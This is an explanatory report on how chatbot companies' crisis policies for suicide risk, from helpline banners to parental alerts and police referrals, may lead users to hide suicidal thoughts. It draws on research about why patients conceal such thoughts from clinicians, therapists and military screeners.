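# Chatbot crisis policies and the concealment of suicidal thoughts

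## What chatbots do when a user mentions suicide, and the claim about concealment

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots built for general use, not as mental health services. People still use them to talk through personal troubles, and some write about wanting to die. The companies have crisis policies that set out what happens when a user signals a risk of suicide or self-harm. The responses range from showing the user a crisis line number and letting the conversation continue to contacting a parent or the emergency services.

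Critics say that the heavier responses backfire because people at risk learn to hide suicidal thoughts or go elsewhere. If so, policies meant to catch emergencies cause some to go unnoticed. But if the critics are wrong, a company that softens its policy on their advice will miss people it could have reached and gain nothing.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users (Dataconomy, 2025), so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or intent. Ideation is passive if a person wishes to be dead and active if the person thinks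 of killing themselves.

OpenAI called these figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods changed. It also has to accept that its detector will flag some people who are not in danger, because otherwise it would miss too many who are. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, since the same person may be counted in many weeks.

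### From a helpline number to a call to the police

The mildest response is to recommend contacting a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person and then continue the conversation. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner with helplines and a tool for writing a short personal safety plan. A detection system separate from the chatbot triggers the banner. If the user dismisses it, it does not return for about two hours. Using these resources does not affect the user's account, and Anthropic does not send conversations to the helplines. The banner also appears for people who are in no danger, because under Anthropic's published protocol the system looks for fiction centred on suicide and for users who want to help somebody else. ChatGPT refers American users to 988, the national crisis line, and British users to Samaritans, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when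 they need it most* (2025).

A chatbot can also repeat the referral each time the user declines it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 chatbots the same scripted refusals. Some stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, while others still recommended it after ten.

A hard stop ends the conversation or the subject and leaves the user with only a scripted referral. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Crisis Now that chatbots usually send a person who says they are suicidal somewhere else. This describes some products better than others. Nepal and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 chatbots they tested offered to keep talking in the great majority of their replies after a refusal, although they tested the underlying models without the extra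 filters that companies may add to their apps. There is a case against hard stops even if they don't lead people to conceal suicidal thoughts. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue that a chatbot may do harm simply by cutting off someone it could have helped.

Some steps change who or what handles the conversation. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would move some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models take longer to work through context before they answer.

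Human review is a larger change, because a stranger now reads the conversation. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at a teenager's case after software flags it. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, unless the parents have opted out. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that some of these alarms will be false but considers that better than staying silent. It later added Trusted Contact, which alerts someone an adult user has chosen in advance. Meta also has people check each flagged chat with its Meta AI chatbot, and it alerts the parent if a teenager's intent is ambiguous, according to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). Google appears to be building something similar for Gemini. When Schenck described the plan in November, in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when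 kids discuss self-harm* (2026), Gemini had no way to report chats to parents.

The companies have diverged on the most drastic response, contacting police or ambulances. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later it was deciding when to do so, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be found. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, reserved police notification for threats to others. For self-harm, it listed crisis resources, parental alerts and trusted contacts. Meta announced in July 2026 that it was building a way to contact emergency services about any Meta AI user, adult or teenager, who seems at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year.

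Users will notice a hard stop, but they may never learn that a reviewer read their messages and decided to do nothing. A response cannot make users cautious until they know about it.

### The claim, step by step

The claim about concealment is a causal one, and each link in it can fail:

1. A user expects that mentioning suicide will carry a cost, such as losing the conversation, frightening a parent or finding police at the door.
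2. The user judges that this cost outweighs the help that telling would bring.
3. The user hides the risk.
4. The service loses the signal on which its crisis policy acts, and so gives no referral and raises no alert.

This chain starts with what the user believes about the policy, which may be quite different from what it contains. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people who have lived through suicidal crises avoid helplines if a call could lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. Helplines generally keep conversations confidential except when there is an immediate and serious safety risk, and Anthropic tells its users this. A person may still fear the exception. Someone who reads that one company is preparing to call the emergency services may also assume that every chatbot calls them.

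In the second step, a person tells if the good they expect from telling is greater than the chance they give to an unwanted response multiplied by how bad that response would be for them. A helpline banner is nearly certain to appear but does almost no harm. A police visit is rare, but someone who has been through a forced hospital stay may find the prospect so frightening that even a small chance of one is enough to stop them from telling. The claim about concealment could therefore be true of alerts and police calls but false of helpline numbers, so evidence about one response should not be used as evidence about another.

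The same inequality implies that a policy changes the behaviour only of people who are close to the balance between telling and staying silent, and nobody knows in advance how many they are. People who would never tell anyone, or who are desperate to be heard, act the same under any policy. An alert may even make some people more likely to tell, because it raises b for a teenager who wants a parent to find out but cannot begin the conversation.

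The harm from concealing suicidal thoughts depends on what the service would have done had it known. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even where the chatbot kept recommending one. If referrals do so little, a person who hides them from a service that offers no other help loses mainly the conversation, though that can still be a serious loss. Stacey Freedenthal, on the website Speaking of Suicide (2025), considers it better to confide in a chatbot that responds well than to be entirely alone with suicidal thoughts. If the service would have alerted someone able to come to the house, the person may also miss being rescued.

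### Four ways for the signal to disappear

The claim that people will hide suicidal thoughts covers at least four outcomes, though arguments about crisis policies often treat them as one. The service's records look different for each.

| Result | What the user does | What the service has on record |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Deliberately denies, omits or plays down suicidal thoughts | An ordinary conversation, or a reassuring answer that is false |
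| Rewording | Still raises the thoughts, but in indirect terms | Ambiguous text that software may miss |
| Withdrawal | Stops raising the subject, or stops using the service | Silence |
| Displacement | Takes the subject to another service because the first one restricts or reports it | Silence |

Rewording obscures the risk least, because the person is still talking about suicide and a better detector or an attentive reader might still understand. Concealment is worse for anyone trying to judge risk, since a false denial can reassure them. Withdrawal is hard to judge as good or bad. Of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 20% sought professional care after talking to the chatbot and 18% talked to a friend or relative, and someone who has done either may no longer need to raise the subject with a chatbot. The effect of displacement depends on where the person goes, and critics most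 fear a move to a service with no safeguards.

### Evidence for, evidence against, and rival explanations

Evidence for the claim has to show that the policy causes people to conceal suicidal thoughts. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to be told that disclosure leads to nothing, a referral or an alert, and then compared how many disclosed. Lower disclosure under heavier consequences would strongly support the claim. A drop in disclosure after one service tightened its rules would also be good evidence if there was no drop at a similar service that kept its rules the same. People's own statements that they kept quiet for fear of the consequences are weaker evidence, because people do not always know or remember their reasons.

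The claim would be weaker if people disclosed suicidal thoughts just as often under heavy consequences as under light ones, if they hid them just as much from a service that cannot report them to anyone, or if users kept confiding in the chatbot after their parents received an alert.

Annoyance with helpline messages does not settle whether chatbot crisis policies lead people to conceal suicidal thoughts. One person surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues grew frustrated with a chatbot that mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and then went to sleep. The referral failed, but this does not show whether the person said less the next time. The survey also recruited only people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, so it could not reach anyone who had avoided chatbots altogether for fear of what using one might trigger.

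Even without crisis policies, some people would hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of being a burden. In the same survey, 33% said they had turned to a chatbot for fear of being judged by other people, and 26% for fear of being a burden. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems, most of whom already had clinical care, and found that fear of being a burden was the most common reason for confiding in AI. Under the interpersonal theory of suicide, the belief that others would be better off without you contributes to the wish to die, so people who hide their thoughts for this reason may be at particular risk. The belief that one ought to cope alone would also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts.

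Severity of illness is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The most severely ill people are often the least willing to seek help, which Nepal and colleagues call help negation, and they are also the most likely to trigger a crisis policy. A study that only compared users who had met a hard stop with users who had not could therefore find that the first group stayed silent more often, even if the hard stop had no effect.

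Shame and the fear of being a burden are sometimes compatible with the claim, because they are much of the reason people choose a chatbot over a person. If a chatbot alerts a child's mother, it exposes the child to the judgment and sense of being a burden that the child was trying to avoid, so the policy and these motives may act together. Separating their effects requires a comparison that changes the policy while keeping the person's reasons the same.

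### Why a company cannot see concealment in its own data

A chatbot company learns about suicidal thoughts from what people type. To give ChatGPT more context, OpenAI has had it draw on earlier conversations as well as the current one. This may help when people reword what they say, but earlier conversations also contain only what the person chose to write. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to that history. Clinicians often do have access to it, yet they still class some people as low-risk who soon afterwards act on thoughts they never expressed.

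The 0.15% estimate has the same limitation. Suppose a company begins alerting relatives, and the number of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning falls from 1.2 million a week to 1 million. Some of the missing 200,000 may feel better or have found a therapist. Others may have stopped mentioning suicide, switched to a different chatbot, or started hinting. The company may also have changed its detector at the same time; OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones. The company couldn't distinguish these explanations from the count alone, and could easily mistake the fall for success.

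To tell these cases apart, researchers need a second source of information about the same people, such as an anonymous survey, a later interview with a clinician, or hospital and death records. Each source has gaps. A survey of current users misses people who have stopped using the chatbot, and a record of a suicide attempt doesn't show why the person didn't disclose suicidal thoughts beforehand.

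## Why patients say they hid suicidal thoughts

Researchers can ask people who have hidden suicidal thoughts, afterwards and anonymously, why they did it. The studies so far cover people who hid these thoughts from therapists, doctors, relatives and friends, not from chatbots. They are still relevant to chatbot policies because people can report, at least roughly, what bad consequences they expected from telling someone.

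### Therapy clients and the fear of hospital

Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist to explain why in their own words. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalization, which clients expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

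Blanchard's doctoral thesis, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (2017), had already described a larger group of 107 patients who hid suicidal thoughts. They came from two waves of one online survey, and the 66 from the second wave are almost certainly the same 66 people as in the article. The thesis and the article should therefore not count as separate findings, and the agreement between 70% in the article and 73% in the thesis adds little evidence.

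Blanchard's team recruited 1,345 current or recent therapy clients through Craigslist. The ads invited people to a general survey on psychotherapy, so nobody signed up to talk about suicide. Respondents picked the topics they had been dishonest about from a list, and some of those who picked suicidal thoughts then answered an open question about what made honesty hard. Three coders sorted 448 statements from these answers by type of reason. Most people gave more than one reason.

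The most common reason was fear of being hospitalized, which 56 of the 107 (52%) mentioned without being prompted. Patients also feared unwanted medication (11%), family, friends or colleagues finding out (8%), and damage to a career or degree (4%), often as results of a hospital stay. One parent feared that their child would go into foster care. Including vaguer fears, 73% mentioned some practical consequence. After hospitalization, the most common single reasons were a belief that they would never act on the thoughts (21%), a wish to stop suicide from taking over the sessions (17%), embarrassment or shame (16%), and some fault in the therapist (16%).

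Nine people (8%) hid their suicidal thoughts because they wanted to keep suicide as an option and expected a therapist to intervene. A gentler or better explained policy would not persuade them to disclose, because they feared it would succeed in stopping them.

The most useful comparison in the thesis is with 612 other clients in the same survey who had been dishonest about something else, such as sex or drug use. Both groups chose their reasons from the same short list. Among clients who hid suicidal thoughts, 62% chose embarrassment and 73% chose practical consequences, compared with 61% and 14% of the others. Embarrassment seems to go with hiding almost anything from a therapist, while fear of consequences goes with hiding suicidal thoughts in particular. This comparison supports the claim about concealment better than the 73% alone.

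Blanchard also asked what the therapist could do to make honesty easier. Of the 64 who answered, 32 wanted some assurance about reporting. Twenty of them wanted a promise that the therapist would not report them, eight wanted to know in advance what would trigger a report, and four wanted a say in the decision. Ten wanted the therapist to ask them directly. Thirteen thought that nothing would help.

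### Why other surveys put embarrassment first

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) found a different ranking of reasons in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*. In 2015 they surveyed two online samples of American adults, one of 2,011 people with an average age of 36 and one of 2,499 people aged 50 or over. They asked whether respondents had ever avoided telling a clinician (any doctor or nurse) about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Among people who had had suicidal thoughts, 38% of the first sample and 37% of the second had withheld them. The most common reason was embarrassment (73% and 71%), followed by not wanting to be judged or lectured (66% and 53%).

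The form of the question explains part of the difference. Levy's respondents ticked reasons on a list, while Blanchard's first wrote their reasons freely, and 60 of them later ticked a list. Embarrassment rose from 16% in the written answers to 62% on the list, while practical consequences stayed at 73%. Blanchard suggests that people may take embarrassment for granted and leave it out, or may find it embarrassing to mention. But the list can't explain why hospitalization is missing from the top of Levy's ranking, because Blanchard's clients still chose practical consequences most often when they used a list.

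Levy and colleagues also pooled the reasons for all four topics, and someone who hides a sexual assault has less cause to fear a psychiatric ward than someone who hides a wish to die. Two of the other leading reasons they found also concern consequences, though milder ones. In 62% and 51% of cases people did not want a difficult next step, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist, and in 57% and 53% they did not want the information in their medical record. The findings of the two studies are therefore closer than they first appear.

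Patients' reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts probably depend partly on who is listening. Blanchard summarises a study by Burton Denmark, Hess and Becker (2012) of 558 American college students who had seriously considered suicide and told nobody. Only 7% of the reasons they gave concerned repercussions such as forced treatment or removal from college. Hom, Stanley, Podlogar and Joiner (2017), also in Blanchard's summary, studied undergraduates who had denied suicidal thoughts when someone asked. The most common reason for denying them to psychologists and therapists was embarrassment, although about two-thirds also cited fear of hospital. With psychiatrists, fear of hospital came first. Only 49 students had been asked by a psychiatrist, so that ranking is shaky, but it makes sense that people would fear hospital most when the listener can send them there.

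### Young people, confidentiality and parents

Young people often fear that if they tell a professional, somebody else will find out. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional within the past year. Of these, 191 (39%) had never told the professional about the thoughts, and 80 of the 191 had never told anyone.

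The most common reason on the researchers' list was doubt that the professional would keep the information confidential. McGillivray and colleagues asked only the 191 people who had not told a professional, and 133 of them, about 70%, gave this reason. The article reports it as 26% because it divides by all 513 participants. Of the 191, roughly 40% said that other problems mattered more, and similar shares said that the thoughts would pass or that they expected judgment or a bad response. About a third said that the professional had never asked.

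Hospital was not on the list of reasons, so its absence from the ranking does not show that it was unimportant to patients. In the spaces for other answers, 18 people wrote in a reason, and 11 of these reasons were about fear and the consequences of telling, including hospital. Twenty people wrote in something that would make them more likely to tell, and seven of them asked for assurance that they would not end up in hospital.

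The participants had a median age of 17, so many were probably thinking of their parents when they worried about confidentiality. The sample was too small to check whether the worry was stronger among those under 18. In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) studied silence about suicide among family and friends. They recruited 154 Americans aged 13 to 17 through Instagram and did not require a parent's consent, because requiring it would have excluded many of the people they wanted to reach. Each participant named one person they often shared intimate things with but had never mentioned suicide to. About a third named a parent, another third a different relative, and most of the rest a friend.

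Participants then rated possible reasons from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Not wanting to worry the other person had the highest average, 3.17. Not wanting that person to think of them differently averaged 2.63, and fear of judgment 2.53. Fear of hospital and fear of forced treatment were lesser concerns, averaging 1.86 and 1.76. Spears and colleagues classify not wanting to worry someone as "self-reliance", but it seems closer to the fear of being a burden, which many chatbot users also give as their reason for confiding in software.

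About 28% of these adolescents had told nobody in their lives. They had suicidal thoughts more often than the others and felt closer to the person they had named. Spears and colleagues suggest that closeness may worsen the fear of being a burden, because adolescents have more to lose by upsetting someone they are close to. Teenagers who are close to their parents may therefore be the most afraid of a chatbot alerting them.

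| Study | Who kept quiet, and towards whom | How they gave reasons | Leading reason | Fear of hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard | 107 American therapy clients, towards their therapist | In their own words | Practical consequences (73%) | 52%, unprompted |
| Levy and colleagues | American adults who hid any of four threats, towards any clinician | Ticked a list | Embarrassment (71–73% of cases) | Not among the leading reasons |
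| McGillivray and colleagues | 191 Australians aged 16–25, towards a mental health professional | Ticked a list, with space to add | Doubts about confidentiality (about 70%) | Not listed, but written in |
| Spears and colleagues | 154 Americans aged 13–17, towards a relative, partner or friend | Rated each reason from 0 to 4 | Not wanting to worry the person (3.17) | 1.86 |

### A feared policy harsher than the real one

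Many patients in Blanchard's study who hid suicidal thoughts believed that any mention of suicide would put them in hospital. One woman who had never come close to an attempt told her therapist that she had no suicidal thoughts because she was afraid of being committed. Nine of the 56 who feared being hospitalized also described themselves as low risk. Of the 22 who thought themselves low risk, 64% also mentioned some unwanted practical consequence. Patients who do not know which disclosures would lead to hospitalization hide even mild thoughts that would probably never have led to any intervention.

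McGillivray and colleagues note that psychologists in Australia, the United States and Britain have no legal obligation to report a young person's suicidal thoughts unless there is an immediate and specific risk that only reporting can avert. They add that many clinicians are confused about when to break confidentiality. Patients may therefore be right to think they can't predict what a therapist will do.

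Similar uncertainty was prominent in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, by Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026). They ran two online discussion groups with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Participants feared that a professional would report them to the authorities or have them hospitalized. One student at a university outside their home state held back from a counsellor partly because they did not know the local reporting laws. Even people who know the rules may not know how a clinician will interpret them. One of Blanchard's respondents had learned that therapists act on "immediate risk", but wondered whether that meant a week, a month or a year.

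Calling clients' fear of hospitalization "exaggerated" is partly the researchers' inference. Blanchard did not test what clients knew about the triggers for hospitalization, and nobody checked how their therapists behaved. Blanchard concedes that the clients may have read nervous therapists accurately. One respondent thought asking her differently would not help, because her therapist had called 911 the last time she was honest.

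Other respondents had already been in hospital and were afraid of going back. One was admitted as a child after a sexual trauma, found the ward frightening, and had never since told anyone when suicide seemed a valid option. A therapist's explanation of the threshold for hospitalization does little for patients with such memories, though it may help people who have never been in hospital talk more freely.

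Stories from other people may also shape what patients expect. For *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (2026), Roske, Ragnini and colleagues collected 98 of the most viewed TikTok videos from searches about lying to therapists and doctors. The videos had more than 73 million views in total. Of the 90 that gave a reason for hiding symptoms, 31 (34.4%) presented honesty as something that gets punished. Seventeen of the 90 mentioned wanting to stay out of hospital, and nine described a hospital stay that followed an honest answer. In one, the creator wears a hospital gown and, in the caption, blames having told a therapist the truth.

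Those percentages describe popular videos, not patients. The researchers searched for videos about lying, and the videos covered psychiatric symptoms in general. Jokes about tricking a therapist may also spread more widely than accounts of being helped. Shame rarely came up, perhaps because people who feel very ashamed don't post about it. The researchers do not know whether the videos make viewers less likely to tell a clinician about their symptoms. The creators were telling a potentially huge audience what they would not tell one professional, and Roske and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to confide in people who cannot hospitalize you.

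Ghosh and colleagues also asked their participants about a hypothetical automated text service for making a safety plan. Some thought they might open up more to a program than to a helpline worker, because it would not judge them, but they wanted assurance that they would stay anonymous. One worried that someone could trace the messages through the phone number.

Blanchard recommends explaining early and slowly what triggers a report, what usually happens next, and how passive suicidal thoughts differ from active ones. One objection is that a patient who knows exactly what triggers a report can stop just short of saying it, and some respondents wanted to know for that reason. Blanchard replies that clients already choose what to disclose, but with worse information. That is plausible, but the thesis leaves future experiments to test whether explaining the triggers makes people more open.

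### What stated reasons leave open

None of these surveys can show that fear caused people to hide their suicidal thoughts. Blanchard studied only people who had hidden them, so we can't tell whether clients who spoke up were just as afraid of hospital. Some people may also have cited fear afterward because "They would have locked me up" is easier to write than "I was ashamed". The jump in reported embarrassment from 16% to 62% shows how much answers can depend on how the question is asked.

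The surveys do not measure the size of the effect either. Among McGillivray's young Australians in treatment who had suicidal thoughts, 39% hid them, and 52% of Blanchard's clients who hid such thoughts gave fear of hospital as a reason. If both figures held for everyone in treatment who has suicidal thoughts, about one in five would hide them and give that reason. This estimate combines two countries and two age groups. Even a better one would count the people who name the fear, not those who would talk if it went away. Most of Blanchard's concealers had other reasons too, and someone who also fears distressing her mother may stay silent after a therapist has dealt with her fear of hospital.

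People also predict poorly what they would do under a different policy. In Blanchard's study, 60 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts ticked the circumstances in which they would be more honest. Of these, 52% chose knowing that the therapist would not over-react, compared with 23% of clients who had hidden other things. Yet 55% of those who had hidden suicidal thoughts said they would probably never be more honest about them with anyone. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given both answers, unless different people skipped each question. Clients can easily wish for a therapist who never over-reacts, but they would struggle to recognise one in advance, so the 52% is best read as showing what people want rather than what they would do.

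It is also unclear whether the people who stay silent are in the most danger. In the Australian survey they were less severely affected on average, and 28% had attempted suicide at some point, compared with 59% of those who had told their clinician. But the survey was done at a single point in time, and an attempt may itself have prompted the disclosure. The American adolescents who had told nobody had more frequent suicidal thoughts than those who had told someone, but no more attempts. Recruitment probably obscures part of the answer, because the Instagram advertisement mentioned suicide, which may have put off people who avoid the subject, and Ghosh and colleagues excluded anyone with a recent intense wish to die. Blanchard did not measure how severe the respondents' thoughts were, so the 73% may be people in little danger, people close to an attempt, or a mixture.

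## How much people disclose when the consequences differ

Clients in Blanchard and Farber's study said they hid suicidal thoughts because they feared being hospitalized. Researchers can also measure concealment without asking people to explain it. Some have looked up what people said when last asked about suicidal thoughts before they died by suicide. Others have asked people much the same question under two conditions, one in which someone was more likely to act on the answer.

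### Last answers before a suicide

*How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 studies published since 2000. About half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before, as had about 30% of those who attempted suicide. About half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. Obegi concluded that a denial alone is a poor guide to risk.

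Some single studies found higher figures. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, read the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or immediately after discharge. They found that 78% had denied suicidal thoughts when the subject last came up, and that 30 of the 76 had been admitted because of such thoughts. If the 78% covers all 76 patients, at least 13 of those 30 first reported suicidal thoughts and later denied them. These patients may have felt better for a while. They also had a reason to deny the thoughts, since patients who still report them can expect closer watching and a later discharge.

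The figure also depends on what counts as not disclosing. *Incidence of suicidality in people with depression over a 10-year period* cites a systematic review in which 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts, a category that could include people whom nobody asked. There are often other signs besides the patient's answer. Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* examined the last 30 days of life of 157 patients who died by suicide. Most of their charts recorded earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts, current anxiety or agitation, and trouble sleeping.

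None of this gives the share of people at risk who conceal their suicidal thoughts. A researcher who starts from deaths leaves out everyone who spoke up, got help and survived. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of dying without treatment. If 800 tell a clinician about their suicidal thoughts, 200 deny them, and treatment prevents three-quarters of the deaths among those who tell, 20 people die in each group. Half of the dead denied their suicidal thoughts, although only a fifth of the people at risk did. The better treatment works, the larger the share of deaths among people who denied their thoughts.

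The US Army's periodic health assessments avoid this problem by starting with everyone, but the screening question still misses most soldiers who go on to attempt suicide. *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* (2025) draws on more than a million assessments of 452,473 soldiers between 2014 and 2019. Soldiers who had denied being suicidal made 95% of the attempts in the next six months. A statistical model built on a wide range of administrative records did much better, with the quarter of soldiers it ranked at highest risk accounting for 69.5% of attempts. But suicidal thoughts can begin within six months of an honest "no", so the 95% includes both soldiers who hid their thoughts and soldiers who had none when they were asked.

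### Thoughts that come and go

Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours. In later interviews, some patients who attempted suicide after reporting no thoughts of self-harm at a screening said they had no such thoughts that day. Others said they concealed their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of control over their own lives.

In *Detecting suicidal thoughts*, Gratch, Choo and colleagues (2021) used a phone app to ask 51 adults with major depression about suicidal thoughts six times a day for a week, to catch thoughts that pass quickly. An interviewer then asked about the same week, and 58% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts in the app said they had had none. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) apparently describes the same study, reporting that nearly 60% of those who disclosed such thoughts in the app denied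 them by telephone less than 24 hours later. Obegi told the magazine that when people disclose on paper and then deny it in person, "the problem is us", meaning the way clinicians ask.

*Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* (Shin, Gratch and Cha, 2025) points to memory instead. An app prompted adolescents from the New York area five times a day for two weeks. Within a week of the last prompt, they joined a video call, filled in a survey about the same two weeks and answered an interviewer's questions. The app, survey and interview used the same four statements and seven-point scale. Of the 48 adolescents who reported suicidal thoughts in the app, 20 (42%) denied them on the survey and 17 (35%) denied them to the interviewer. If a human listener had silenced them, more of them should have reported the thoughts on the survey than to the interviewer.

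Those who later denied suicidal thoughts had also had milder ones. They had reported them on about 5 occasions, against 21 for the others, and their worst rating averaged 1.9 on a scale where 1 meant none, against 3.6. Psychologists have found that people judge a past experience largely by its worst point and its end, so someone who had a few faint thoughts in a fortnight may sincerely recall having none. The two groups did not differ in how much stigma they attached to mental illness. The researchers promised confidentiality and no safety check in an exit survey, and everyone who replied said their earlier answers were accurate. Shin and colleagues concluded that evasion was probably not the main cause of the denials, though with 48 adolescents they could have missed a modest effect.

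Memory is a weaker explanation for the adults' answers. In the study by Gratch and colleagues, participants who denied their suicidal thoughts to the interviewer were no less likely to have a history of suicidal behaviour than those who confirmed them, so their cases were not obviously milder.

Past suicide attempts give a cleaner test of disclosure than suicidal thoughts, which can fade between visits. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* examined the hospital records of young people who disclosed an attempt at one visit and did not disclose it at a later one. The later visits were more often for a medical complaint than a psychiatric one. Fear might explain why they did not disclose the attempt again, but so might the setting, since a teenager who has come in with a broken wrist may see no reason to mention it. Staff had completed the records unevenly, and the researchers could not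 establish why anyone stayed silent.

The wording of a question also affects how much people disclose. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 of 1,570 participants answered "no" when asked if they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. When those 332 then chose from a list of thoughts, 46 (14%) picked one that amounted to "I should" or "maybe I should", and another 38% picked a passive thought, such as a wish to be dead. They gave both answers minutes apart in the same questionnaire, and the consequences of answering had not changed. A comparison that uses two different questions can therefore show a gap that has nothing to do with fear.

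### Telling a research assistant but not the clinician

*Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?*, by Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, compares what patients told two listeners with different powers. The researchers recruited 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York between 2016 and 2019. Each patient first saw a clinician, usually a psychiatrist in training, and within two weeks met a research assistant, typically a psychology student in their early twenties. Both asked about suicidal intent, which is narrower than suicidal thoughts.

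Of the patients, 10.4% disclosed intent only to the research assistant, 5.6% only to the clinician and 2.1% to both. In total, 97 patients told the assistant and 60 told the clinician. The researchers link the gap to shame and fear of losing autonomy, and suggest that patients found the assistants less threatening because the assistants seemed far removed from treatment.

Talking to the assistants could also have consequences, since they warned patients at the start that they would tell the clinician about any high, imminent risk. The gap has several other possible causes. The assistants were under no time pressure, were not responsible for the patient's life and may have been warmer. They also spoke to patients second, after the patients had already discussed the subject once. The questions differed too. The assistant asked about thoughts accompanied by some intention of acting on them,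 while the clinician noted whether the patient indicated an intent to end their life "at some point".

Fear is hard to accept as the main explanation when 44 patients told only the clinician. Someone afraid of being hospitalized would not confide in the person able to arrange it and then deny everything to a student. Only 16 of the 141 patients who told anyone told both, which suggests that a good part of the difference comes from mood, wording and chance. But if only chance were at work, about as many patients should have told only the student as told only the clinician, and 81 told only the student, nearly twice as many.

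The patients who told only the assistant were more depressed than those who told only the clinician, with average scores of 1.37 and 1.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. They were also more anxious, both at the time and by temperament. When the researchers put all the characteristics into one model, anxious temperament and extraversion predicted which one a patient told, but current symptoms no longer did. In McGillivray's study of young Australians, by contrast, those who kept quiet were less severely affected than those who spoke up. A clinician who relied on what these outpatients volunteered would have missed some of the most distressed ones.

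### Soldiers who know who will read the form

Military studies come closer to isolating the effect of consequences on disclosure, because researchers can give soldiers similar questionnaires and change who sees the answers. Anestis and Green (2015), in *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, gave 789 members of the US National Guard two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff, and that nobody would report answers to the other. Suicidal thoughts were reported by 9.4% on the measure without consequences and 6.0% on the one that could lead to a referral.

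Since the same soldiers completed both measures, differences between people cannot explain the gap. But the mismatches ran in both directions. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts on the private measure, 61.5% denied them on the one that could lead to a referral. Of those who reported them on the referral measure, 39.0% denied them on the private one. That is roughly 45 soldiers who disclosed them only on the private measure and 18 who disclosed them only on the referral measure. Fear of referral cannot explain the 18. If accidental mismatches were about equally common in both directions, the prospect of a referral may have kept some 27 soldiers from disclosing, or a little over a third of the 74 who reported suicidal thoughts in private. The researchers did not vary the order of the two measures, so tiredness or second thoughts may also have contributed to the gap.

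*Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (Vannoy, Andrews, Atkins and colleagues, 2017) compared how soldiers having a health check after deployment answered an anonymous questionnaire, a questionnaire linked to their health assessment and a clinician's questions in the assessment itself. Soldiers reported suicidal thoughts in 5.1% of the anonymous answers, 3.0% of the linked ones and 0.9% of the clinical interviews. Of those who reported such thoughts anonymously, 56.4% had told nobody about them.

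The first drop, from 5.1% to 3.0%, is between two written forms, and the main difference is that someone can identify the soldier from the later form. The second drop is steeper and harder to interpret, because the soldier also has to disclose suicidal thoughts aloud to a clinician. *Underreporting of Suicidal Ideation among U.S. Army Personnel* (2018), a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, notes that the questions also differed in timing and wording.

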